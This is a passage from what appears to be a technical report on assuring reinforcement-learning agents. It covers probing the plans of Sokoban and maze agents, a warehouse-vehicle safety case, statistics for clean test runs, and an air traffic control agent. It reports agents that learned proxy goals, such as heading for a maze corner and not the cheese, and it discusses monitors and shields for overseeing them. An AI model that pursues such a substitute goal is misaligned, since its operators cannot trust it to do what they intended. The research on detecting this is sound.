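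The agent never returns to about four squares in five, so a probe that always answered "never" would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the true "left" squares that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect probe scores 1. These are the ranges across the four directions for the network's last layer:

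| Concept | Squares the probe can see | F1 from activations | F1 from the board itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 | 0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.81–0.88 | 0–0.31 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.40–0.42 |

The one-square baseline has almost no chance of predicting well, because the contents of a single square rarely indicate which way anything will move. The 3 × 3 rows are the fairer comparison, and they still show a large gap.

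Researchers can also use the method to reject a guess. The team tested whether the agent stores an ordered list of its next ten actions. Probes for this list did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they took a whole layer as input, so the agent probably doesn't plan that way.

When the researchers drew the probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one level, the first route ran down a corridor that the box would have blocked, but within a few passes through the network, a longer, workable route replaced it. This suggests the agent evaluates its plans, but the evidence consists of examples, many from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see.

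Extra computation improved the plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did. The agent also solved more of the harder levels. The size of this benefit depends on the network's design. After waiting, a related agent with nine layers and one pass per move solved an additional 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels, while another with one layer and nine passes per move solved only 0.8% more.

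For the interventions, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one, and counted how often the agent then solved the level the long way:

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random numbers | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random numbers |
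|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers often worked too, which shows why the comparison is necessary. In the first layer, the 56% success rate for the box's route is much less impressive given that random numbers achieved 31.5%. The results from the last layer are strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probe reads. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, which the team rotated and reflected.

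The layer from which probes decode a concept most accurately may not be the layer where the network uses it. In the nine-layer agent, probes decoded the agent's plans for boxes slightly more accurately from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but changing the sixth layer redirected the boxes far more often than changing the eighth.

### How the network builds a plan

A probe can detect a plan without showing how the network computed it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this process from the weights of another network with the same three-layer design. That network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, the activations show the plan directly. For example, a high activation on a square in a "push right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square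 to the right.

Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend the plan. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is square 5. The network first activates "push right" on square 1, because the box is there, and on square 4, because it is next to the target. One kernel copies activation a square forward and another copies it a square backward, so squares 2 and 3 become active next, completing the route. Weaker kernels turn the route when it can't continue straight.

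Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels spread back along the route until the route fades and another can take over. When two routes for one box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, and both routes stayed active.

An experiment that changed the network's activations gives firmer support to the claim that the agent evaluates its plans. The researchers collected cases in which part of a route faded next to a negative activation, then made that activation positive. In channels that represent moves more than about ten steps ahead, this kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases. In channels for nearer moves, it did so in 48.9%, possibly because negative activations there also have other functions.

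No single measure shows how much of the agent's behaviour this mechanism explains. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of medium-difficulty levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to an equal number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. So the path channels do most of the long-term planning, but the other channels also contribute.

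Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes its plan. They trained four more networks from different random starting points, and these developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

The researchers also used their account to predict behaviour that ordinary play would not reveal. The agent usually takes the shortest route, as expected when every step reduces its reward, but nothing in the path channels seemed to measure length. The researchers suspected that the network favours whichever route it completes first. In one level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, they started the network with both routes already drawn except for their last two squares, and the agent took the longer one. When they left three squares missing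 from the longer route, it took the shorter. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a policy can appear to have learned the intended preference when it has learned a substitute that usually gives the same result.

They could also explain why the network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, could not solve a zigzag level larger than 15 × 15. Its activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 allowed it to solve such levels up to 25 × 25.

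### Moving a target from inside

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the CoinRun experiments, also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. In one version, the cheese was always near the top right corner during training. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went to the corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

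In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels were active where the cheese was. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in 11%. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

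The team then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although some locations were much harder to target than others. Changing a single activation could therefore redirect the agent, but this does not prove that these channels contain the agent's goal. They may only record where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the agent goes there. An engineer who found an "obstacle" channel in the delivery vehicle would also have to test whether the vehicle avoids what the channel detects.

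A follow-up study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found a different arrangement in an agent that collects three coloured keys and a gem. Some channels in the first layer detected particular objects, but the channels in later layers responded to all the objects, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of these later layers changed the agent's first choice from the blue key (93% of the time) to the green one (94%). According to the study, such a change might not work through the mechanism the network normally uses. Many of its other interventions, on single channels, needed values far outside the normal range. It is therefore risky to assume that a new policy stores its targets in the same way as one already studied.

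### Measuring what an analysis missed

Researchers can estimate how much they have overlooked by comparing a change inside the network with the equivalent change in its environment. In small mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the average probability, per step, that the agent would follow the path to a chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square produced a higher probability than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese they had not found.

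Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, made a similar comparison with a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. They traced which objects detected by one layer of the network raised or lowered the network's estimate of success. This helped them explain individual failures. In one, the agent, which has no memory, jumped into a buzzsaw that a moving enemy had briefly hidden. They also found that the network sometimes mistook one thing for another. Its estimate of success once dropped from 94% to 85% because it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

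To test their analysis, the researchers changed the weights so that later layers no longer received the signal for buzzsaws. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, and was no worse at avoiding other hazards, which confirmed that the signal mattered. But when they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit had therefore produced only about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered, so the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

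This kind of analysis can also mislead engineers about an agent's goal. In these levels, coins and long walls both appear at the end. Hilton and colleagues point out that if reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Either way, the estimate would be almost the same during training. So a large positive score for the coin is weak evidence that the agent would seek a coin somewhere else, and engineers would still need to move the coin to find out.

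The researchers could understand more of a network when its training levels were more varied. Two of them examined networks trained on different numbers of levels and judged whether each feature made sense. On average, they could interpret about 20% of the features after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000. Their judgements were subjective, and they could sometimes guess which network they were looking at. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a policy trained in a narrow simulator will be more likely to fail in new conditions, and it will be harder to find out why by inspecting it.

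### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. Such probes can only find concepts that somebody has already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts.

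They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. Let $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ be the network's activations at move $t$ of the better and the worse line. The team searched for a list of weights $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Each $v$ is a candidate concept that motivates the better line. (For concepts describing something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not learned but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fit human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

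Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the group was small and the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers also found the concepts hard to put into words.

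This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn from an opaque policy. It is less useful for supervision, because answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's own move. That standard is sensible in chess, where the program is stronger than any person. Training doctors the same way on a sepsis policy would teach them to agree with it even when it was wrong.

### From game boards to vehicles

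These methods are harder to apply to a vehicle or a robot, partly because the Sokoban and maze networks store information in grids that match the board, which lets a researcher look up a particular square. The delivery vehicle's actor has two layers of 256 units that are not arranged this way. Bush and colleagues think their three steps could apply to any agent, but they expect that matching places in the network to places in the environment will fail for simple networks that control robots in the MuJoCo simulator. Researchers would have to probe a whole layer of these networks at once, and might also need non-linear probes.

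For the vehicle, researchers could train a probe on the network's activations to predict which side of the obstacle the vehicle will pass two seconds later, and compare it with a probe trained on the 48 sensor readings. They could then push the activations towards "left" and measure the wheel speeds. A vehicle can turn slightly or sharply, so they should predict both the direction and the size of the change in its path. They should also check that the vehicle still reaches its goal, because one that swerves left and stops has not changed its plan in any useful sense.

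Researchers also need to recreate the situation they want to study. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, notes that isolating an agent's behaviour means reproducing both the environment and the actions that led to it. With a language model, a researcher can often write a suitable prompt instead. A good simulator largely solves this problem for the vehicle, but researchers cannot return a sepsis patient to an earlier state and try a different dose.

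### What an adopter can learn from this

Internal evidence is much better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. If an intervention shows that a vehicle steers towards where its goal usually is rather than towards the goal itself, the adopter has good reason to reject the vehicle or have it retrained. But researchers who look for such a fault and find none may have probed for the wrong concept or missed a second mechanism, as happened with the cheese and the buzzsaws.

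Tests of behaviour often take less work than studying the network's internals. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal without any study of its activations. An adopter should therefore ask for internal evidence mainly when ordinary tests can't settle a specific suspicion, for example because two possible goals lead to the same actions in every situation the engineers can create. Internal evidence can also suggest new tests, such as the Sokoban level with routes of 13 and 7 squares.

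Reading a plan before the agent acts could also be useful during operation. A display might show that the vehicle is about to cross an unsafe zone while there is still time to stop it. But the plans that the Sokoban probes read often contained mistakes, especially early on, and a probe may become unreliable in conditions unlike those it was trained in. The supplier would have to measure the probe's missed warnings and false alarms, as with any other sensor.

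A supplier that offers internal evidence should name the concept, report the baseline, and write down the expected effect of each intervention before trying it. It should also make the equivalent change in the simulator and report how the effects differ, which is the best available sign of what the analysis missed. The adopter doesn't need to understand the network, but the supplier needs people who can do this work. Researchers studying a Sokoban network inspected 96 channels by hand and built on earlier studies of the same design, but still left some behaviour unexplained.

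Retraining adds to the work because the channels' roles can change. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program to label the channels of their other networks automatically. On the network they had already labelled by hand, it found the box and agent channels with an F1 score of only 0.74. A supplier should therefore repeat the interventions after each retraining.

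## Building and judging the safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular place. A supplier may have test results, a few proofs, a shield and a study of the network's activations, but still need this argument to show that its system is safe enough. The supplier starts with a claim, such as "this vehicle can deliver goods in this warehouse at acceptable risk", divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then check whether the evidence supports the smaller claims and whether those claims together establish the original one.

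### The delivery vehicle's six stages

Imrie and colleagues developed AMLAS-RL at the University of York by adapting a method designed for supervised learning. Each of AMLAS-RL's six stages adds part of the safety argument.

In Stage 1, the team sets safety requirements for the vehicle without assuming any particular technology:

- It must reach its destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
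- It must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, because a hazard study found that longer exposure could seriously endanger the goods.
- It "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1".

The collision requirement is ambiguous. It most likely means that the chance of a collision must be at most 0.1 per mission, since that is the limit the team later checks.

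In Stage 2, the team turns these into requirements for the learned component. The policy controls all of the vehicle's movements, so the requirements carry over unchanged. If the network only detected pedestrians, the team would instead have to work out how many it could safely miss. The team also warns the designers that avoiding the obstacle and the zones may conflict with reaching the goal.

Stage 3 differs most from supervised learning, because a simulator takes the place of a fixed data set. The team asks whether the simulated sensors match the real ones, whether the simulated vehicle moves as a real one would, whether training covers the whole operating area, and whether the agent meets important situations often enough. It then produces three plans:

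- The training plan places everything at random and starts with 500 attempts of up to 500 steps each. That is twice as long as the energy would last, which gives the agent time to explore.
- The internal test plan consists of 1,000 random missions with the real energy limit.
- A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the system. It has 500 random missions and 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The verifiers also use 5,000 runs to build a simplified probabilistic model of a mission and calculate its risks.

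In Stage 4 the developers design the reward, train the policy and run their own tests. In Stage 5 the verifiers run theirs.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random missions | Missions starting near the obstacle | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
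| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The missions that start near the obstacle fail two requirements, so the team goes back to Stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. Once a version passes, the team moves to Stage 6, where it tests that version in complete deliveries and records the sequence of states that leads to each error. If there are errors, the team could return to Stage 4 or add a shield.

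### What a reviewer would question

The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team checks the average across missions. If a quarter of missions spent 50 steps in the zones and the rest spent 4, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of missions broke the limit. A reviewer should ask what share of missions went over 20 steps.

The success rate is also too close to the 60% limit to be confirmed with so few runs. A policy with a true success rate of 58% would score 60.2% or better in 1,000 missions about one time in twelve. If the true rate is 60.4%, the team would need about 40,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that it is above 60%. The 57.6% success rate in the missions near the obstacle could also easily be bad luck. The team was still right to go back, because a supplier has to show that the vehicle meets each requirement, and the vehicle spent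 50% more time in unsafe zones in those missions than in the random ones.

About 32% of missions in the developers' tests failed because the vehicle ran out of energy, while collisions accounted for fewer than half of the failures. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units of energy on average, so something was keeping the vehicle from its goal for a very long time in the missions that ran out. A reviewer would want to see recordings of those missions.

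The formulas for the simplified model seem to swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so taken literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only with the codes switched back, but the apparent error is a good reason to have an outsider read every formula. The model also doesn't prove anything about the network, because its probabilities come from test runs and it includes the distance to the obstacle but not the direction.

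### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ for which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty clean runs therefore support a limit of about 0.1, which is the vehicle's collision limit. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean runs, and one in a billion takes about three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the supplier would need 47 runs instead of 30 to support a limit of 0.1.

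One in a billion per flight hour is the usual target for catastrophic failures in large aircraft. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed could get through them in about four months, so computing power is not the main difficulty. The difficulty is that the runs count in full only if the simulator is right about everything that could cause a failure. Let $\delta$ be the chance that a real mission fails because of something the simulator gets wrong. Then

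$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{simulated}} + \delta.$$

If $\delta$ could be as high as one in a thousand, no number of simulated runs can support a limit below that. Only comparisons with the real world can reduce that figure.

Runs also provide less evidence when they resemble each other. A thousand missions on ten floor plans may reveal little more about how the system will perform on new floor plans than ten missions would.

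Finally, a supplier can pass by chance if it tests enough policies. If it trains 20 policies that each fail 10% of the time and gives each one 30 runs, there is a 58% chance that at least one gets through without a failure. Hidden tests protect against this, but each works only once. After the vehicle's developers have gone back to fix its behaviour near the obstacle, that test is no longer hidden, and the verifiers need new ones.

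### An air traffic control agent

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages most UK air traffic. It develops AI agents that direct aircraft in a simulation of UK airspace. A case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes one of these agents advising a controller on live traffic. The controller can accept, change or reject each recommendation, and gives all instructions to pilots.

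This supervised trial is a scenario, and the case study says the agent is still in simulation. Karp and Iannotta report plans for a more cautious trial in 2026, in which an agent would receive live data through a one-way link but direct only simulated aircraft. In March 2026, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) called Bluebird a research partnership and mentioned no live trial. In August, Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) still described AI advice to controllers as a possibility and said the project's assurance framework was in development.

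*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that directs two aircraft at the same altitude through an artificial sector. Every six seconds it receives ten numbers and either does nothing or turns one of the aircraft 10 degrees left or right. Software combines repeated turns into a single instruction, such as "turn right 70 degrees".

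At each step the reward is roughly

$$\left(e^{-(c/6)^2}-1\right) + 0.3\,r_a + 2\left(\frac{d}{150}-1\right)e^{-(m/5)^2}.$$

Here $c$ is an aircraft's distance from the centre of its route, $d$ is the distance between the aircraft, and $m$ is how close they will come if they continue as they are, all in nautical miles. The term $r_a$ discourages frequent instructions. It is −1 just after an instruction and rises to 0 over the next minute.

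A reviewer can learn a lot from this formula without inspecting the network's weights. The agent loses 0.63 points a step when an aircraft is 6 miles off route, even if it is still inside its 20-mile-wide airway. It loses 0.59 when two aircraft are 30 miles apart and due to pass at exactly 5 miles, the required minimum. Experienced controllers should judge whether those priorities are right. The agent can also earn up to 35 bonus points at the end of a run for leaving at the correct point, staying in the sector and using fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. None of the bonus depends on keeping the aircraft apart, although the agent will already have lost points if they were on course to come too close.

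The network's inputs include the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other but not the other aircraft's heading, so they might be almost the same for crossing traffic and head-on traffic.

In 100 simulated runs with two aircraft in a made-up sector, the aircraft came within 5 miles of each other once. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such events is therefore just under 5% of runs. The agent also gave an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run, or one every 22 seconds, so a controller would struggle to review them all.

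### Taking the trainees' exam

NATS has adapted the exercises from its course for new controllers so that software can take them. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which instructors watch an agent handle three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. The instructors grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a certified assessor then decides whether each is satisfactory.

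According to the case study, the reinforcement learning agent completed this qualification, but the published results cover only two other agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes. In January 2025, Falcon passed only coordination and Hawk passed nothing. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS blamed one agent's failure on a lack of processing power, which limited how far ahead it could plan. Hawk's developers changed its rules in response to the examiners' comments, and by August it had passed everything except safety.

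Hawk failed on safety even though it never let two aircraft get too close. Trainees have to ensure that aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. The examiners noted six occasions when Hawk did not do this, plus one unsafe instruction. This is a strong argument for using expert examiners. Three exercises without a loss of separation would, by themselves, support only a failure rate below 63%.

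The exam is still weaker evidence about a network than about a person. Examiners can assume that a trainee who does well on one crossing conflict understands crossing conflicts in general, but the CoinRun and Go results showed that this assumption can fail badly for a trained policy.

The exercises are also only as realistic as the simulator. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues compared their simulator with the training college's simulator and found average position errors of about a quarter of a mile or less. They checked by hand the few aircraft with large errors. Because they did not compare their simulator with real aircraft, the safety case would need further evidence before the agent advised anyone about live traffic.

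### Three audiences for an explanation

When the agent recommends a turn, the controller needs an explanation within seconds, in the language controllers use with pilots, of why this aircraft should make this turn now. A suitable explanation would be "turn A left because B is closing from the right; if B were 5 miles further away, no turn would be necessary". The supplier can test this by moving B in the simulator and checking whether the agent still recommends the turn. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes software that lets controllers interrupt, query and replay a simulated run, which would make this test fairly easy.

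Engineers need to know which part of the reward shaped a decision and how certain the policy was. They might also monitor the critic's estimate of future reward as a warning signal. A sudden drop could mean that a conflict is developing, or merely that an aircraft will stray from its route, so before relying on this signal they would have to compare past drops with what happened next.

The regulator needs evidence that the agent meets the standards for controllers. It also needs records of who chose the reward and why, what traffic the agent was trained on, and which version was used in each test.

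### If it works but nobody knows why

One question in the case study is whether an agent that consistently performs well should count as safe when its developers cannot fully explain its recommendations. Controllers already trust some tools because of how they perform. One controller told the researcher who wrote the article in Stuff that colleagues were nervous when automatic conflict alerts were introduced, but gained confidence as they learned when the alerts were wrong. However, a bad recommendation can create a conflict, which is more serious than a false alert that mostly wastes attention.

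Test results leave two main gaps: rare failures and untested situations. Each kind of evidence in the earlier sections can fill part of them.

Current verifiers could probably prove properties of this network, which has only 128 hidden units, fewer than half as many as each ACAS Xu network. Choosing which properties to prove is harder. The sensible-sounding rule "never turn towards a nearby aircraft" would forbid turning behind crossing traffic, which is a standard technique.

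A shield could reject any instruction that would leave the aircraft needing further help to stay 5 miles apart. This is close to the examiners' standard, and NATS controllers already have tools that predict the effect of a possible instruction. The shield would have to allow for wind and slow pilot responses. It would not help if the agent failed to recommend a necessary turn.

Explanations could help the controller notice a missing turn, but only if trials with planted errors show that they do.

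A study of the network's internals could test whether it computes how close the aircraft will come to each other. The reward depends on this distance, but the inputs don't include it. If a probe found only the current distance, engineers would know to test fast head-on traffic much more heavily.

Together these could justify limited use. An agent whose reasons are unknown could reasonably advise a controller in one sector if a separate check keeps aircraft apart, controllers catch errors planted in its advice, and they can manage the traffic without it. It should not direct aircraft by itself, because then the safety case would depend on its rarest failures, about which there is almost no evidence. The agent would also have to do clearly better than Hawk on the same exercises, because otherwise NATS would gain nothing by accepting an agent whose reasons are unknown.

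### Monitoring and re-approval

Approval applies to a fixed policy in stated conditions, and both can change. The Bluebird agent was trained on complete and accurate data, but live radar can have gaps and flight plans can be out of date. Its recommendations might then become unreliable without visible signs. A separate monitor should therefore check the age and completeness of the data, and alert the controller to continue without the agent when the data are inadequate.

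The number of recommendations that controllers reject is a useful measure, but a fall may mean either that the agent has improved or that controllers have stopped checking. Regular simulator sessions with planted errors can distinguish the two. Serious failures should be too rare to show a trend, so the operator should also count less serious faults like those Hawk's examiners recorded.

Retraining produces a new policy, even if the reward and the network's design stay the same. The count of clean runs goes back to zero, and the supplier has to repeat the proofs, the hidden tests and any internal study. A shield that does not depend on the policy stays valid, which can save a lot of work. The safety case also needs a review when the sensors, routes or mix of traffic change, even if the weights do not.

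### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Use.** Where will the system operate, what may it do without a person, and what takes over if it stops?
2. **Requirements.** Does each one have a number, a unit and a level of confidence? Do the tests measure that number, or only an average?
3. **Reward and inputs.** What does the reward leave out? Can the policy tell apart situations that need different actions?
4. **Simpler alternatives.** How well does a readable policy do on the same tests?
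5. **Simulator.** Who compared it with the real world, and how large could the remaining error be?
6. **Tests.** Did an independent team write them and keep them hidden? How many versions of the policy took them, and what were the results in the hardest situations?
7. **Proofs and shields.** Who agreed the properties beforehand? What do they assume about the world, and how often does the shield step in?
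8. **Explanations.** Do they stay true when someone changes the supposed cause? Do they help the actual supervisors catch errors in the time available?
9. **Internal evidence.** What did the supplier predict before each intervention, and how much of the behaviour remains unexplained?
10. **Monitoring.** Which signals will the operator watch, at what values will it act, and who has the authority to stop the system?
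11. **Changes.** Which changes to the policy, the equipment or the surroundings require new approval, and which tests must the supplier repeat?
12. **Records.** Could an investigator reconstruct any decision, with the exact version of the policy that made it?

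## What reinforcement learning and deep learning researchers can take from each other

The evidence in a safety case comes from two research communities that mostly work separately. Researchers who build readable policies or explain an agent's actions usually judge their work by the agent's score, the size of the policy and sometimes a user study. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who study the internals of trained networks, mainly test whether changing a network's activations has the predicted effect. Language models trained by reinforcement learning have brought the two communities closer.

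### Build a readable policy or study the trained one

InterpPol, a workshop on interpretable policies, first met in August 2024. Its organisers, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, argue in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that explanations of a trained network are often unfaithful to it, and that a map of important inputs does not show why an input matters. They want policies whose rules refer to objects and relations, so that people can find and correct faults. They acknowledge that distilled trees grow too large to read, that direct training can be unstable, and that both need inputs that people can understand. The questions in InterpPol's *call for papers* (2024) include how to compare a tree with a program, whether readable policies are easier to verify, and whether every problem with readable inputs has a readable solution.

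In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) take the opposite view and want researchers to explain the trained network itself, without restricting its design or extracting a simpler model. They argue that readable designs often reduce performance, that distillation methods such as VIPER scale poorly, and that neither approach captures behaviour that emerges only when many agents interact. They suggest identifying agents that play similar roles, decoding messages that agents have developed, and removing a dangerous behaviour without retraining. Most of these are proposals for research, not results. They also warn that direct explanations of a network can be illusory and often have little predictive power.

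The evidence favours each side on different tasks. A tree of 9,757 nodes that controls a running robot is too large for anyone to read, which supports Poupart and colleagues. But in Pong, a readable tree showed that the agent was relying on the wrong paddle, after maps of the network had looked sensible. A readable policy makes sense to try first when a developer's sensors already report meaningful quantities. A developer working with a camera-driven robot or dozens of interacting agents may have to study the network instead. The two sides already share their work, and Poupart presented research on the internals of chess-playing agents at the first InterpPol.

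### Applying language-model tools to agents

A network usually keeps track of more things than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes several of them. Researchers on language models often separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. It turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of features $\mathbf{f}$, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training minimises

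$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations (1.4, 1.4) by setting the first two features to 1.4 each, a total of 2.8, or by setting the third feature alone to 2. Training favours the third feature alone. If that feature stands for one thing the policy tracks, such as an obstacle on the left, a researcher can see it directly.

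Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders on agents. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies them to policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent must discover an unstated rule for sorting shapes into buckets. Its autoencoder learns both to rebuild the activations and to predict the agent's action scores. The study then compares the features with concepts such as the chosen shape and bucket. Predicting the scores keeps information that affects behaviour, but it also makes a match between the features and the agent's choices less impressive, because the autoencoder learned to predict those choices.

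Studies like these need an ordinary probe as a baseline. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes using sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Robot developers should expect the same problem when lighting or objects change, until someone shows otherwise.

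Circuit analysis, which looks for the small set of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour, is harder to transfer to reinforcement learning. In language models, researchers typically find a circuit by running two nearly identical prompts and swapping activations between them. With an agent, they alter the scene instead of the prompt. The altered scene has to be one that could really occur, and the effect of a swap may appear only many steps later. Poupart and colleagues suggest using an automated search to separate the actor from the critic when both share one network. So far, though, the detailed account of the Sokoban agent's planning has depended on people inspecting channels by hand.

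### Known answers and whole sequences

Reinforcement learning researchers can offer small environments in which an explanation is clearly right or wrong. CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, so moving the coin tests any claim that the agent seeks it. Nobody can write down the true reward for a helpful answer to a medical question. A method for finding a network's goal should therefore work in a maze before anyone relies on it for a language model. Success in a maze isn't sufficient, though, because some game-playing networks are unusually easy to study.

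Reinforcement learning researchers also have more experience explaining sequences. Most circuit studies of language models explain how the model chooses a single next word. Anthropic said in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it took people a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words.

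In 2025, Paul Bogdan and colleagues instead reran a model's reasoning many times from a chosen sentence, both with that sentence and with one of different meaning in its place, and compared the final answers. This resembles comparing the $Q$ values of two actions. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer most. An investigator could use the same method to find the few decisions in a long run that deserve closer study.

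### Turning an explanation into a proof

Formal guarantees are the third thing to borrow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an account of how a network works to prove a minimum level of average performance. They prove a statement of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b,$$

where $M$ is the network, $t$ is an input, $l$ is the correct answer, $f$ is 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is the guaranteed accuracy. Each proof has two parts. A mathematical argument establishes that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design, and the researchers then run that program on the actual weights.

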